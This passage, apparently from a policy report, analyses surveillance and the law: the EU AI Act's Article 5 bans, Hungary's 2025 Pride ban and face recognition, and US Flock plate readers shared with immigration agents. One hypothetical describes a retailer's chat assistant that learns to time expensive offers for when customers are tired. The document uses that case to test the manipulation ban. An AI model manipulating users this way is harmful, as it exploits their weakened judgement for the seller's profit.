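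Two cities with contrasting outcomes also cannot show how common either outcome is. A better test would compare many cities that bought similar systems, including pairs that differ on only one factor.

Tbilisi is a third case. Georgia's government bought 30 Chinese face recognition cameras in December 2024, after it had suspended talks on joining the EU and people had begun to protest almost daily. It also raised the fine for blocking a road tenfold, to 5,000 lari, and has sent fines by post to people the cameras identify. Sega reports that one protester, Giorgi Chanturia, had received 74 fines totalling 370,000 lari, about 15 years of average wages, by the time he spoke to BIRN. He is appealing against the fines and does not intend to pay. Persistent protest and a history of EU ties did not keep the cameras out of use in Georgia. But these cameras arrived after the protests had begun, whereas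 SHARE had five years to campaign between Belgrade's first cameras and the mass protests.

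## The EU's bans and Hungary's law against Pride

Serbia is only a candidate for EU membership, so Brussels can reward its government but cannot take it to the EU's court. Hungary is a member, and in March 2025 its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify marchers with face recognition. An EU ban on most live face recognition by police had taken effect six weeks earlier. Hungary is therefore a test of what a legal ban achieves against a government willing to defy it.

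### Five bans on behavioural control

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans uses of AI that the EU considers too harmful to allow. Five of these uses concern behavioural control. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on them two days later (Radel-Cormann, *Prohibited AI practices*, 2025).

| Practice | When the ban applies | What stays legal |
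|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Open persuasion; manipulation that does little harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | A system exploits someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same distortion and harm | Exploiting a weakness that is not on this list |
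| Social scoring | A system rates people over time on their behaviour or character, and the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or has nothing to do with where the data came from | Using repayment records to decide on a loan |
| Crime prediction | A system predicts that a person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Helping a human assess someone whom verifiable facts already link to a crime |
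| Live remote biometric identification | Police use it in a publicly accessible place | Searching for missing people and certain victims; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

The word "solely" leaves a large gap in the ban on crime prediction, because police can avoid the ban by adding other information to the profile. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about places. The ban on social scoring is broader and applies to companies as well as governments. It would probably prohibit an AI system that kept people off trains for petitioning officials, a punishment that some local rules in China allow.

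Even for a permitted purpose, police may identify people in real time only if their country has passed a law allowing it and a judge or independent authority approves each use. In an emergency, they may start first and request approval within 24 hours. They may look for a suspect this way only if the offence is on the Act's list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and joining a banned march is far too minor an offence to qualify.

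A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so the Hungarian parliament could exempt the Hungarian police. The rules on fines took effect in August 2025, after that year's march. The EU's main remedy against a government is for the Commission to sue it in the EU's Court of Justice, which can take years.

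### A shopping assistant that learns when people are tired

The ban on manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, is the hardest of the five to apply. Suppose a retailer trains a chat assistant to maximise sales. The assistant learns that customers who type slowly and make mistakes late in the evening are more likely to accept expensive offers, so it saves its most expensive ones for those moments. No engineer asked for this, and nothing in the software is labelled "tired". One customer, Anna, buys a €60 gadget every week just before midnight.

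Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions for the ban in *Prohibited practices* and describes them as cumulative, so a regulator must prove all of them to show that the retailer has broken this ban.

It is easy to prove that the retailer uses an AI system, but harder to prove that the system uses a prohibited technique. Anna can read every message, so the messages are not subliminal in the sense of sounds or images too brief to notice. If the assistant falsely tells her that only one gadget is left, stock records can show the deception. If it only times its offers, the retailer will reply that shops have always put sweets by the till. The retailer can also point out that the Commission's guidelines do not treat personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The regulator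 can answer that the assistant picks the moment when this customer's judgement is weakest, and that she cannot notice it doing so. To prove this, the regulator could run the assistant on simulated customers who differ only in how slowly and badly they type, and see whether the offers change.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. That helps the regulator, since the assistant learned the technique by itself. But the Act refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and the retailer's lawyers would argue that "purposefully" requires intent.

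The regulator must also show that the technique changed what people did. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* requires the technique to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Nobody can observe what Anna would have done if the offer had come at noon, but an experiment could measure the effect on customers as a group. Suppose the retailer switches off the timing for 100,000 randomly chosen customers and leaves it on for another 100,000. If 3,000 people in the first group buy the gadget and 4,000 in the second, the timing produced about 1,000 extra sales. Nobody can tell which of the second group's 4,000 purchases those were, so the chance that the timing caused any particular one is only about 25%.

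The ban covers distorting the behaviour of "a group of persons", so the group figure may be enough. But the retailer could say that the extra customers were persuaded, or had more time to shop in the evening, and that their judgement was not impaired. It also owns the data and has no reason to run an experiment that might incriminate it.

Most such cases would probably fail the test of significant harm. Under Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, such harm includes sufficiently important effects on people's health or finances. Buying one €60 gadget hardly qualifies, especially since EU law generally lets online shoppers return it within 14 days. Anna's habit would cost her €3,120 over a year, which might qualify if she is poor. The 1,000 extra sales bring in €60,000, but if each customer loses only €60, the retailer may have manipulated all of them without significantly harming any.

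The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, and tiredness is none of these. The ban would be easier to apply if the assistant had learned to target people who were behind on their debts.

The test does have one clear advantage over relying on consent. It makes no difference whether Anna clicked "accept" when she signed up.

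### The law of March 2025

On 22 February 2025, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, spoke about banning that year's Budapest Pride. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025), his MPs proposed constitutional amendments on 11 March to support a ban, and on 17 March they proposed a bill, which parliament passed within a day. Than and Komuves reported in *Hungary bans Pride parade in crackdown on LGBTQ+ community* (2025) that a new opposition party was surging in the polls at the time.

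The bill, in force from 15 April, changed three statutes:

- The assembly act now required police to ban any gathering that broke section 6/A of the child protection act, a provision from 2021 against showing or promoting homosexuality and gender change to minors.
- Attending a banned gathering of this kind became an infraction, a category of minor offence. The fine could reach 200,000 forints, about €500, according to *Macaristan'da olaylı oylama!* (2026), a Turkish news report.
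- Police could now use face recognition for any infraction, including jaywalking. Previously the offence had to be punishable by custody, as HCLU's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* explains. HCLU is the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union.

Simon, Iwańska and colleagues (2025) describe how they believe the system works in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*. Police film the gathering, as they commonly do, and send still images to a database run by a forensic institute. The database holds templates made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, so it covers most adults and not only people with a criminal record. Software returns the five closest matches, at least four of which will normally be the wrong person, and an officer decides which of them, if any, is the person in the picture.

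### Whether a short delay still counts as live

The AI Act bans live identification. Simon and colleagues argue that Hungary's system counts as live even though it compares still images. The Act's definition includes short delays, so that nobody can avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a match is live unless the delay is so long that the person has probably left. If police photograph a marcher and identify her five minutes later, while she is still in the crowd, the match is live, but it wouldn't be if they ran the same photograph days later. Simon and colleagues think that the 2025 law gave police a direct connection to the database, which would let them identify people within moments.

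Hungary could also argue that the EU's ban concerns criminal offences, whereas attending a march is only an infraction. Simon and colleagues reply that the Court of Justice looks at the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its name. If only the name counted, any government could avoid the ban by relabelling its crimes.

Their reading of the definition is convincing, but their account of the facts is less certain. They call it an assumption based on the legislation, and they had asked the Hungarian police for information and asked the EU's AI Office to make its own enquiries. The law allows fast matching but doesn't require it, so the government could have promised to delay matching until everyone had gone home.

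People who expect a fine in the post two weeks after the march have almost as much reason to stay at home as people who expect an officer to approach them in the crowd. The AI Act's preamble mentions the deterrent effect on assembly as a reason for the ban, but whether the ban applies depends on when the identification happens. The Act's separate rules for identification after the event were not yet in force.

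Other European law may protect marchers better, because it doesn't depend on the delay. A Commission spokesperson told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that identifying people during or after Pride would be illegal under the General Data Protection Regulation. Simon and colleagues, who also oppose the Hungarian law, think the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. The European Court of Human Rights had also ruled against Russia in the case of Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow activist identified in the metro. Hungary, unlike Russia, was still bound by that court.

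### What the Commission did

In March 2025, a spokesperson told Euronews that the legality of Hungary's plans under the AI Act would depend on whether police identified people live or afterwards. By May, the Commission was examining the plans, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. In a letter quoted in Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*, campaigners urged the Commission to take "immediate, decisive steps".

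Coverage of the Hungarian case mentions complaints under Article 5 but no fine or court judgment. Regulators elsewhere in the EU may still have enforced the article.

### The march and the charges

Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared the Pride march a municipal event, which he argued did not need police approval. The police disagreed and banned it. Three days before the march, the city government still planned to hold it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025).

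Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025. *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026) reports that the organisers put the crowd at 350,000 to 400,000. *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”* (Vatai, 2026) puts it at more than 300,000, compared with 35,000 in 2024. Organisers have an interest in high numbers, but even half of 300,000 would be more than four times the 2024 crowd.

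In July, the police said they would not penalise people for taking part. It remains unclear whether they had run any faces from the march through the database. But in November, a submission to the United Nations by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and two other groups reported that organisers of some banned events were under criminal investigation. Prosecutors later charged a mayor over the Budapest march and an activist over a smaller Pride march in the city of Pécs.

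### What the election changed

On 12 April 2026, Orbán lost power after 16 years to Péter Magyar, whose party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority. Magyar is a former member of Orbán's party and had largely avoided the subject of LGBTQ rights during the campaign, according to Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026). Later that month, the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 law on which the Pride ban depended broke EU law.

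Police and prosecutors changed course before parliament had changed the law. In late May, Budapest's police chief said his force had found no reason to ban the 2026 march. Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026) reports that prosecutors announced on 4 June that they had dropped the charges over both 2025 marches. Magyar argued that the police could have allowed the 2025 march under the same rules, and said his government would amend them if civil society groups thought it necessary, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026).

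Nine days before the 2026 Pride march, six civil society groups asked the government to repeal the ban and the penalties for marchers, and to restore the old limits on face recognition. They also wanted a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). The march took place legally on 27 June, with all the 2025 rules still in force.

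On 13 October, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the bans on portraying or promoting sexual and gender diversity from the rules on material for children. The amended law covers material that can "seriously impair" a child's development (Wells, *Hungary votes to scrap anti-LGBTQ+ restrictions introduced under Viktor Orbán*, 2026). But Human Rights Watch had warned in September that the bill would leave the restrictions in the assembly act untouched (*Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do*, 2026). TGcom24 reports that the new government has lifted the ban on taking part in gatherings restricted by that act (*L'Ungheria elimina la prima legge anti- Lgbtqia+ voluta da Orbán*, 2026), but this seems to be a mistake or a description of what the police now tolerate. At the end of October, members of the European Parliament who monitor Hungary said that its constitution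 and other laws still contained provisions restricting LGBTQ rights (European Pravda, *У Європарламенті бачать прогрес*, 2026).

By December 2026, the Pride ban was still law but had lost most of its content, because section 6/A, to which the assembly act still referred police, no longer singled out homosexuality. Magyar Nemzet's *Pár órával azután, hogy elfogadták az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026), in a newspaper close to Orbán's party, complains that the new wording is more general. Police who wanted to ban a march would have to argue that it could seriously impair children's development, which is harder but perhaps not impossible under a government sympathetic to a ban. The power to use face recognition for any infraction also seems to have survived, since accounts of the October package describe changes to rules on media, advertising and schools, not policing.

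The legal position could still change in either direction. On 27 November, the Christian Democrats, Orbán's allies, announced that they were asking the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the October law on 15 points, according to 444's *A KDNP 15 pontban kéri a gyermekvédelmi törvény egyes részeinek megsemmisítését* (2026). A week later, the government held a press conference about starting work on a constitution, according to Infostart's *Indul az alkotmányozás* (2026). That work could give the government a chance to remove the provisions that Orbán's party added.

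### What protected the marchers

Article 5 had the least visible effect. It did not stop parliament from passing the law, and no regulator or court is known to have used it against the police. It may have discouraged the police from identifying people in real time at Pride, but outsiders cannot check this without records of how the police used the system. It did give campaigners a precise legal objection to raise with the EU.

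The city government mattered more, because it was an organiser that the police would find hard to intimidate. However, public office didn't protect the mayor from being charged. A private group might have held the march anyway, as the activist in Pécs did, though probably with fewer people.

The crowd protected the people in it because the government would have found it hard to justify sending 300,000 fines in the months before an election, many of them to people who had never been to Pride before. Processing the fines would have been easier. If an officer needed 20 minutes to compare five possible matches with a photograph and issue a fine, fining 300,000 people would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 officers working for a year, which a government could afford. The threat of identification probably drew people to the march as well as keeping some away. Pride's spokesperson, Zita Hrubi, told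 Vatai that much of the 2025 crowd came more out of opposition to the government than to support LGBTQ people. China's White Paper protests were similar in that many people shared a grievance that went well beyond surveillance.

Despite the large turnout, the ban, the fines and the wider use of face recognition remained in force after the march, and prosecutors still pursued its organisers.

The election seems to have had the largest effect. Police banned the march in 2025 and allowed it in 2026 under the same statutes, and the most obvious difference was the government. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at HCLU, told Czene that he suspected Orbán had ordered the 2025 ban. However, the Court of Justice ruled against the underlying law between the two decisions, and that alone might have persuaded the police. The October amendments were meant to bring Hungarian law into line with the ruling. But the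 2021 law had been in force for nearly five years when the court ruled, and a government that had defended it for that long might have been slow to comply.

Face recognition was not why voters chose Magyar, and his government has been quicker to stop using the 2025 powers than to repeal them. Before the 2026 march, Hegyi warned that the assembly act could still provide grounds for harassing marchers in future. An election can restrain the police quickly, but a later government could use the powers again if they remain in law.

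### Whether untested bans are symbolic

A sceptic could reasonably call Article 5 symbolic. Enforcing its ban on manipulation requires evidence held mostly by the company under investigation, and its ban on live identification had no visible effect on the first government to challenge it so openly. If companies and police forces conclude that nobody will enforce a ban, the ban may do harm by reassuring the public that the problem has been dealt with.

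Bans can also work before anyone enforces them. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million. If its lawyers see only a 1% chance of that fine, the expected cost is €7 million, so keeping a manipulative feature that earns €5 million would lose money on average. Lawyers also tend to be cautious about rules that no court has interpreted, and an investigation is expensive even if it ends without a fine.

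The same reasoning is less reassuring when applied to small companies. A retailer with a turnover of €20 million risks a fine of at most €1.4 million, so a 1% chance of the maximum fine costs it €14,000 on average. If the assistant that waits until Anna is tired earns the retailer €50,000 a year, the threat of a fine alone gives the retailer no reason to stop using it.

The threat of a fine hardly deters a government, because a fine on the police moves money from one public budget to another. An unpopular government may also care more about the next election than about a judgment that could arrive years later. Article 5 is therefore likely to deter large companies more than governments, although its ban on live identification is aimed at the police.

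Deterrence is hard to observe because a product that a company decides not to launch leaves little trace. Researchers could look for it by comparing what the same companies offer inside and outside the EU, before and after February 2025. If a shopping assistant targets tired customers in America but not in France, the ban has probably had an effect, even if nobody has paid a fine.

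## Licence-plate readers and immigration enforcement in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's Article 5, so limits on police surveillance come mostly from states, courts and local councils. Councils have been the most active against Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read licence plates. Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce* cites a count by the campaign group Secure Justice, which found that about 300 state and local governments had cancelled or declined to renew Flock contracts in 2026 by early December. Opposition grew after reporters found in 2025 that immigration agents were getting data from the cameras, and people with other objections joined later.

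### From a passing car to a search result

Flock's cameras photograph every car that passes. AI software reads the plate, identifies the make, colour and details such as a roof rack, and stores this in a central database with the time and place. Police can search for one plate, or for every red pickup with a broken window. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) reports that police can also list the cars that visited a particular place, or get an alert when a plate on a "hot list" passes a camera. In August 2026, Flock said it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, scanning plates more than 20 billion times a month.

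Each police customer decides who else can search its data. It can share with agencies it names, agencies in the same state or within a certain distance, agencies nationwide, or nobody. Shops and homeowners' associations also buy the cameras, and many pass their data to the police. Officers must type in a reason for every search, and a log records it.

Data sharing makes even a small purchase valuable, because a town with five cameras can search data from tens of thousands of other cameras. But officers elsewhere can then search for the town's residents, and the town council has no authority over those officers.

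To find a person this way, an agent needs licensing records, which link a name to a plate, and plate-reader records, which link the plate to a place. In July 2025, a television reporter in Washington state found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests people for deportation, and other federal agencies had searched the state's licensing records thousands of times, and that the searches had led to arrests. The state says it has since suspended access for 14 federal agencies.

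### How immigration agents got the data

The University of Washington researchers describe three routes from local cameras to immigration agents:

- Through the "side door", a local officer runs the search for ICE. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed this in May 2025, using a log from the police in Danville, Illinois. It showed more than 4,000 searches that officers around the country had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus.
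- Through the "front door", a police department gives a federal agency direct access. At least eight agencies in Washington state had done this for the Border Patrol at some point in 2025.
- Through the "back door", an agency searches without explicit permission. The Border Patrol searched the data of at least ten Washington police departments in this way.

The researchers could not tell whether Flock had opened the back door or departments had enabled national sharing without realising what it did. Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood learned of the searches only when the researchers told them, and changed their programmes within days, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight departments that had enabled direct sharing, so controlling the settings had not ensured that they knew about the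 searches.

In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock Safety objected that the researchers had never asked it for information and had made many factual errors. But it had already admitted in August 2025 that it "communicated poorly" about a pilot programme for federal agencies. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* shows the extent of federal access. Flock paused the pilots, put federal users in a separate category and removed them from statewide and nationwide sharing.

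After these changes, 404 Media found that ICE was still getting Flock data indirectly, through Florida's wildlife officers, whose usual work is protecting endangered species and policing boats.

### Software that looks for suspicious drivers

An agent who searches for a plate is already looking for a particular person. A privacy advocate quoted in TechSpot (2026) says the Border Patrol also uses AI to look for suspicious driving patterns in plate-reader data, and stops the drivers the AI flags. This is closer to the predictive policing that Chinese authorities want. As with that policing, the targets are rare, and most people who take an odd route have done nothing wrong.

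Other tools identify people rather than cars. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) mentions software under development to help ICE identify deportation targets. Some cities are adding live face recognition to their camera networks, which would give federal agents another kind of local data to request.

Even simple plate reading produces mistakes. Police held a couple at gunpoint in front of their three-year-old granddaughter after a Flock camera read the letter O as a zero. If only one scan in a million went wrong, 20 billion scans a month would produce 20,000 errors, though most of the misread plates would not match a wanted car.

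### Councils that ended their contracts

Several groups count cancellations, but they count different things. The earliest total cited here, from Common Dreams, covers the period up to about the end of May 2026. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that opposes searching plate data without a warrant, publishes a list of places with a reason for each.

| Date | What the count covers | Number | Reported by |
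|---|---|---|---|
| About the end of May 2026 | Flock contracts cancelled since 2021 | 82 | Common Dreams |
| Late August 2026 | Cities and counties that dropped Flock since 2021 | 214, including 90 in August alone | TechSpot |
| 22 October 2026 | Local governments that ended any plate-reader contract since the start of 2025, leaving out pauses and changes of supplier | 284 | Institute for Justice |
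| Early December 2026 | State and local governments that dropped Flock in 2026 | About 300 | Engadget |

The totals come mostly from opponents of the cameras, but all show a steep rise from the summer of 2026. They are still small, since 300 is only 5% of Flock's 6,000 communities. A local survey that doesn't rely on campaigners gives a similar impression. Journalists sent records requests to all 77 Kansas City-area cities with more than 1,000 residents, and KCUR's *More than 2 dozen Kansas City-area cities bought Flock cameras. Here's where* (2026) reports that at least 30 had bought from Flock and four of these had suspended or ended their contracts.

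In August, Flock said that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one. It gave no figure, but if "non-renewals" meant all 165 governments that Secure Justice had counted that year, Flock would have gained about 1,650 cities in eight months. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming At Crossroads Over Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that Flock cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs in December, citing slower growth than expected.

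Immigration enforcement started much of the opposition but does not explain most of the later decisions. The Institute for Justice lists 30 cancellations for October 2026, and does not mention immigration in its short explanation of any of them. It attributes most to privacy, lost trust or complaints from residents, which may include worries about ICE, and others to cost. Maries County in Missouri cancelled after Flock's representatives missed a meeting.

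Police misuse of plate readers drew opposition from people who might have supported ICE. By August 2026, more than 50 officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing the readers, some for tracking former partners, according to a Washington Post investigation cited in Gioino's *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (2026). On 26 August, the Democratic-leaning city of Tempe, Arizona, switched off its cameras, and Republican-leaning Cave Creek followed three hours later. Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse and its mayor agreed that the cameras helped the police, but he thought the risk was too great. Cave Creek objected that it could not protect residents' data once outside agencies had it.

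Cancellations can also encourage more cancellations, because a shared database that attracts members as it grows becomes less valuable when members leave. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew because the tool had become "less useful" after other local governments left.

### Places that kept the cameras

Dunwoody, Georgia, unanimously renewed its Flock Safety contract in April 2026 despite objections from residents. The mayor had her own concerns about who could search the data, so she had lawyers rework the contract first. She credits the cameras with reducing crime, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026). Ellensburg, one of the ten Washington cities whose data the Border Patrol had searched without explicit permission, also renewed its contract, according to DeFlock The USA's *Ellensburg Renews Its Flock Safety Contract* (2026). Denver's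 mayor extended the city's contract after the council unanimously rejected it, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

Flock says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year. It also claims to have assisted in 20% of the cases American police cleared in 2025. The New Republic's *They Voted to Get Rid of Flock Cameras* reports that some scholars reject that figure. Police clearly do solve crimes with plate readers, but "helped" can mean anything from identifying the only suspect to confirming where a known suspect had parked, so these totals do not show how many cases would otherwise have stayed open. Dunwoody's crime rate might have fallen even without the cameras. A comparison with similar towns that never bought them would be better evidence.

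Other places kept the system and tightened the rules. San Francisco and Oakland bar the use of their plate readers for immigration enforcement, and Flock told Fortune (2026) that it can adjust its settings to any local law. The sheriff of Hall County, Georgia, found misuse and cut the number of people with access from 124 to 24. Atlanta audited 115,578 searches and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further review. Such an audit can miss misuse, because an officer tracking an ex-girlfriend can type in a plausible reason.

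Flock has cut the default time it keeps data from 30 days to seven, and now requires a case code before a search. The shorter period limits how far back anyone can trace a driver, but it doesn't affect live alerts. Users may also be able to enter a false case code as easily as a false reason.

### Ending the contract and ending the data flow

New Hanover County in North Carolina voted 4–0 in September 2026 to end its $219,000 contract for licence-plate cameras early. The sheriff disconnected the cameras from the national network and switched them off. Shutting down the cameras took more effort elsewhere. After the council in Plymouth, Minnesota, voted to cancel, the police chief heard nothing useful from Flock for over a week, so he had staff unplug the cameras (Tom's Hardware's *Police Chief physically unplugs Flock cameras after the company ignores contract cancellation*). Henrico County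 in Virginia took down more than 120 cameras itself (TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county*).

Once the cameras are off, Flock deletes stored data on a schedule unless police have tied it to a case. But each agency decides how long to keep the results of its own searches. If a Texas officer looked up a Wilmington driver in May, a September vote to turn the cameras off does not delete the result from the Texas agency's files.

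Residents also drive past plate readers that their own council doesn't control, such as those of neighbouring towns and shopping centres. These keep recording them after the council cancels its own contract. The city of Newburgh, New York, for example, has ended its contract, but the neighbouring town of the same name still uses the cameras.

Some places switch suppliers instead of giving up plate readers. Fresno, California, kept using plate readers but switched vendors and added one condition, according to DeFlock The USA's *Fresno Keeps License Plate Cameras, Switches Vendors* (2026). Privacy experts told Diaz that Flock's rivals are no better (*As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, 2026). Englewood, Colorado, by contrast, ended its Flock contract and, in the same decision, rejected replacement cameras from Axon, another supplier.

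### State laws and lawsuits

By September 2026, 27 states had laws on plate readers, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*. Many set a deadline for deleting routine data, from 21 days in Washington and Virginia to 180 days in Nebraska. New Hampshire requires deletion within three minutes unless the plate matches an active investigation, according to the trade blog Breached.company. Police there can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but they can't search a history of everyone's movements. Fast deletion protects residents from indirect access by immigration agents better than a promise not to share data, because it leaves police with little to hand over.

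Bans on sharing data have been easier to get around. California forbids its police to share plate data with agencies outside the state, including federal ones, but 404 Media found that departments around the country had repeatedly searched Californian cameras for ICE. Illinois prohibits using the data for immigration enforcement, as Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide* points out, yet the Danville log recorded such searches. A state can punish its own police for sharing data but has little power over an officer elsewhere who runs the search. In May 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The search covered Yakima and Prosser in Washington, a state that protects access to abortion.

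Republican-led states have restricted licence-plate readers by withholding state funding and land. Plano, Texas, switched off its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding the technology, and two Florida cities cancelled their programmes after the state barred the cameras from land beside state roads.

Courts have moved more slowly. The Institute for Justice is suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, in federal court for using plate readers without warrants, and both cases were still active in August 2026. California's attorney general has sued the city of El Cajon over its programme, according to the news digest *Flock Surveillance Watch*. A lawsuit can still have an effect before any ruling. In Cumberland, Rhode Island, the council voted 6–1 to end its contract after a false-arrest suit involving the town's cameras.

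### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Flock is also one of six cases in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a study by Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) of how AI supports authoritarian practices. The study compares it with British police vans that recognise faces, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud software SlimmeCheck, the Israeli military's targeting system Lavender, the Xinjiang policing platform IJOP, and the Moscow metro's face recognition system Sfera. The researchers chose systems from different kinds of regime that credibly used AI for surveillance, predictive policing or information control and had enough public documentation in English.

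For each one, they traced ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, development, links to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and what has happened since. At each stage they looked for choices in design or operation that supported any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
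| Coercive capacity | The executive monopolises force and other compulsion | Flock connects local cameras to national police databases, some of them reportedly out of date |
| Accountability erosion | Oversight weakens or disappears | British officers have wide discretion over when using the vans is proportionate |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist, but nobody really enforces them | Police give vague reasons for Flock searches; Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
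| Information control | The state monopolises or manipulates information, including by invasive monitoring | IJOP combines Uyghurs' biometric, medical and phone data |
| Anticipatory repression | Coercion comes before any act | Moscow police detained past protesters ahead of public holidays |
| Boundary control | Rules or categories exclude particular groups | IJOP singles out Uyghurs; SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |

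Sania and colleagues expected these choices to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern by regime. Widespread data integration, for example, appeared in the United States and Britain as well as in China and Russia. They also argue that a fragmented system like Flock's can be hard to control because responsibility is spread among the company, the police and private customers.

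This is good evidence that a democracy can build such tools, but much weaker evidence that democracy makes no difference. The researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practice and left those that restrain it for later work, so a country whose councils regularly cancel such systems could look the same as one where nobody can cancel them. Officials had formally dismantled only one of the six, SlimmeCheck, which was in a democracy. The researchers also collected most of their sources in July and August 2025, before the great majority of Flock cancellations.

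Six selected cases cannot show how common any feature is. Because there is only one system per country, they also cannot separate the effect of the regime from the effect of the system's purpose. A welfare check differs from a military targeting system for reasons unrelated to elections. But the cases do not rule out a pattern. Bernard noticed that, in the study's own examples, information control and anticipatory repression appear only in the systems of the two autocracies, China and Russia. If a feature appeared in two of the six systems at random, the chance that those two would be the autocracies' systems is 1 in 15. This suggests a pattern, but anyone who checks six characteristics has a fair chance of finding one by coincidence.

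### Local checks and the ways around them

In Serbia, hundreds of small surveillance contracts were harder for campaigners to fight than one large one. In the United States, small contracts helped opponents, because each had an expiry date and an elected council or sheriff responsible for it. Tempe's was worth only $80,000. The EFF attributes the successful campaigns of 2025 to a determined council member, organised residents, and shared research on details such as contract expiry dates. Ignoring the issue could also hurt officials politically. Glenrock, Wyoming, has only five Flock cameras, but some residents thought the dispute over them helped to unseat the mayor in November 2026.

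These campaigns got their evidence from public records. Without the Danville log and the Washington audits, councils would have had little more than the company's assurances. But five Washington cities refused to release logs of outside searches, arguing that the logs were not public records because their police had never reviewed them. Under that argument, the public can't find out from the logs who is searching a department's cameras unless the department has reviewed them first.

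Federalism lets Tempe refuse the cameras even if the federal government and the next town want them, but the next town can still keep its own and run searches for ICE. Federal agencies also kept using the shared data. Logs obtained by a Wilmington lawyer show nearly 3.9 million searches of North Carolina's plate data between March and May. About 90% of the searches came from outside the state, and the FBI and the US Postal Inspection Service were among the heaviest users.

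Federal agencies can also buy plate data that local governments refuse to share. In 2018, Vigilant Solutions, another plate-reader company, signed a contract that let ICE flag thousands of plates and get instant alerts when cameras across the country detected them. Local councils have no vote on such contracts or on the cameras in shop car parks.

The Institute for Justice wants police to get a warrant before they search plate data. Unlike a council's rules, a national warrant requirement would also cover the officer in Texas and the agent who asks a local colleague for a favour. Such a law might find support in both parties, since senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, both attacked Flock on the day Tempe switched off its cameras. But Congress would have to restrict federal agencies that have found the data useful.

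## Ranked feeds and persuasive chatbots: what experiments show

Councils could end their Flock contracts because they were the customers. Hundreds of millions of people use social media feeds and chatbots every week, but nobody votes on what the feeds show or what the chatbots recommend. Researchers can still run experiments to test how far they change what people think and do.

### Surveillance capitalism and its critics

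The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her account, companies such as Google and Facebook collect far more data about people than they need to run their services. They use the data to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers. A prediction is worth more if it comes true, so the companies profit by modifying behaviour as well as forecasting it.

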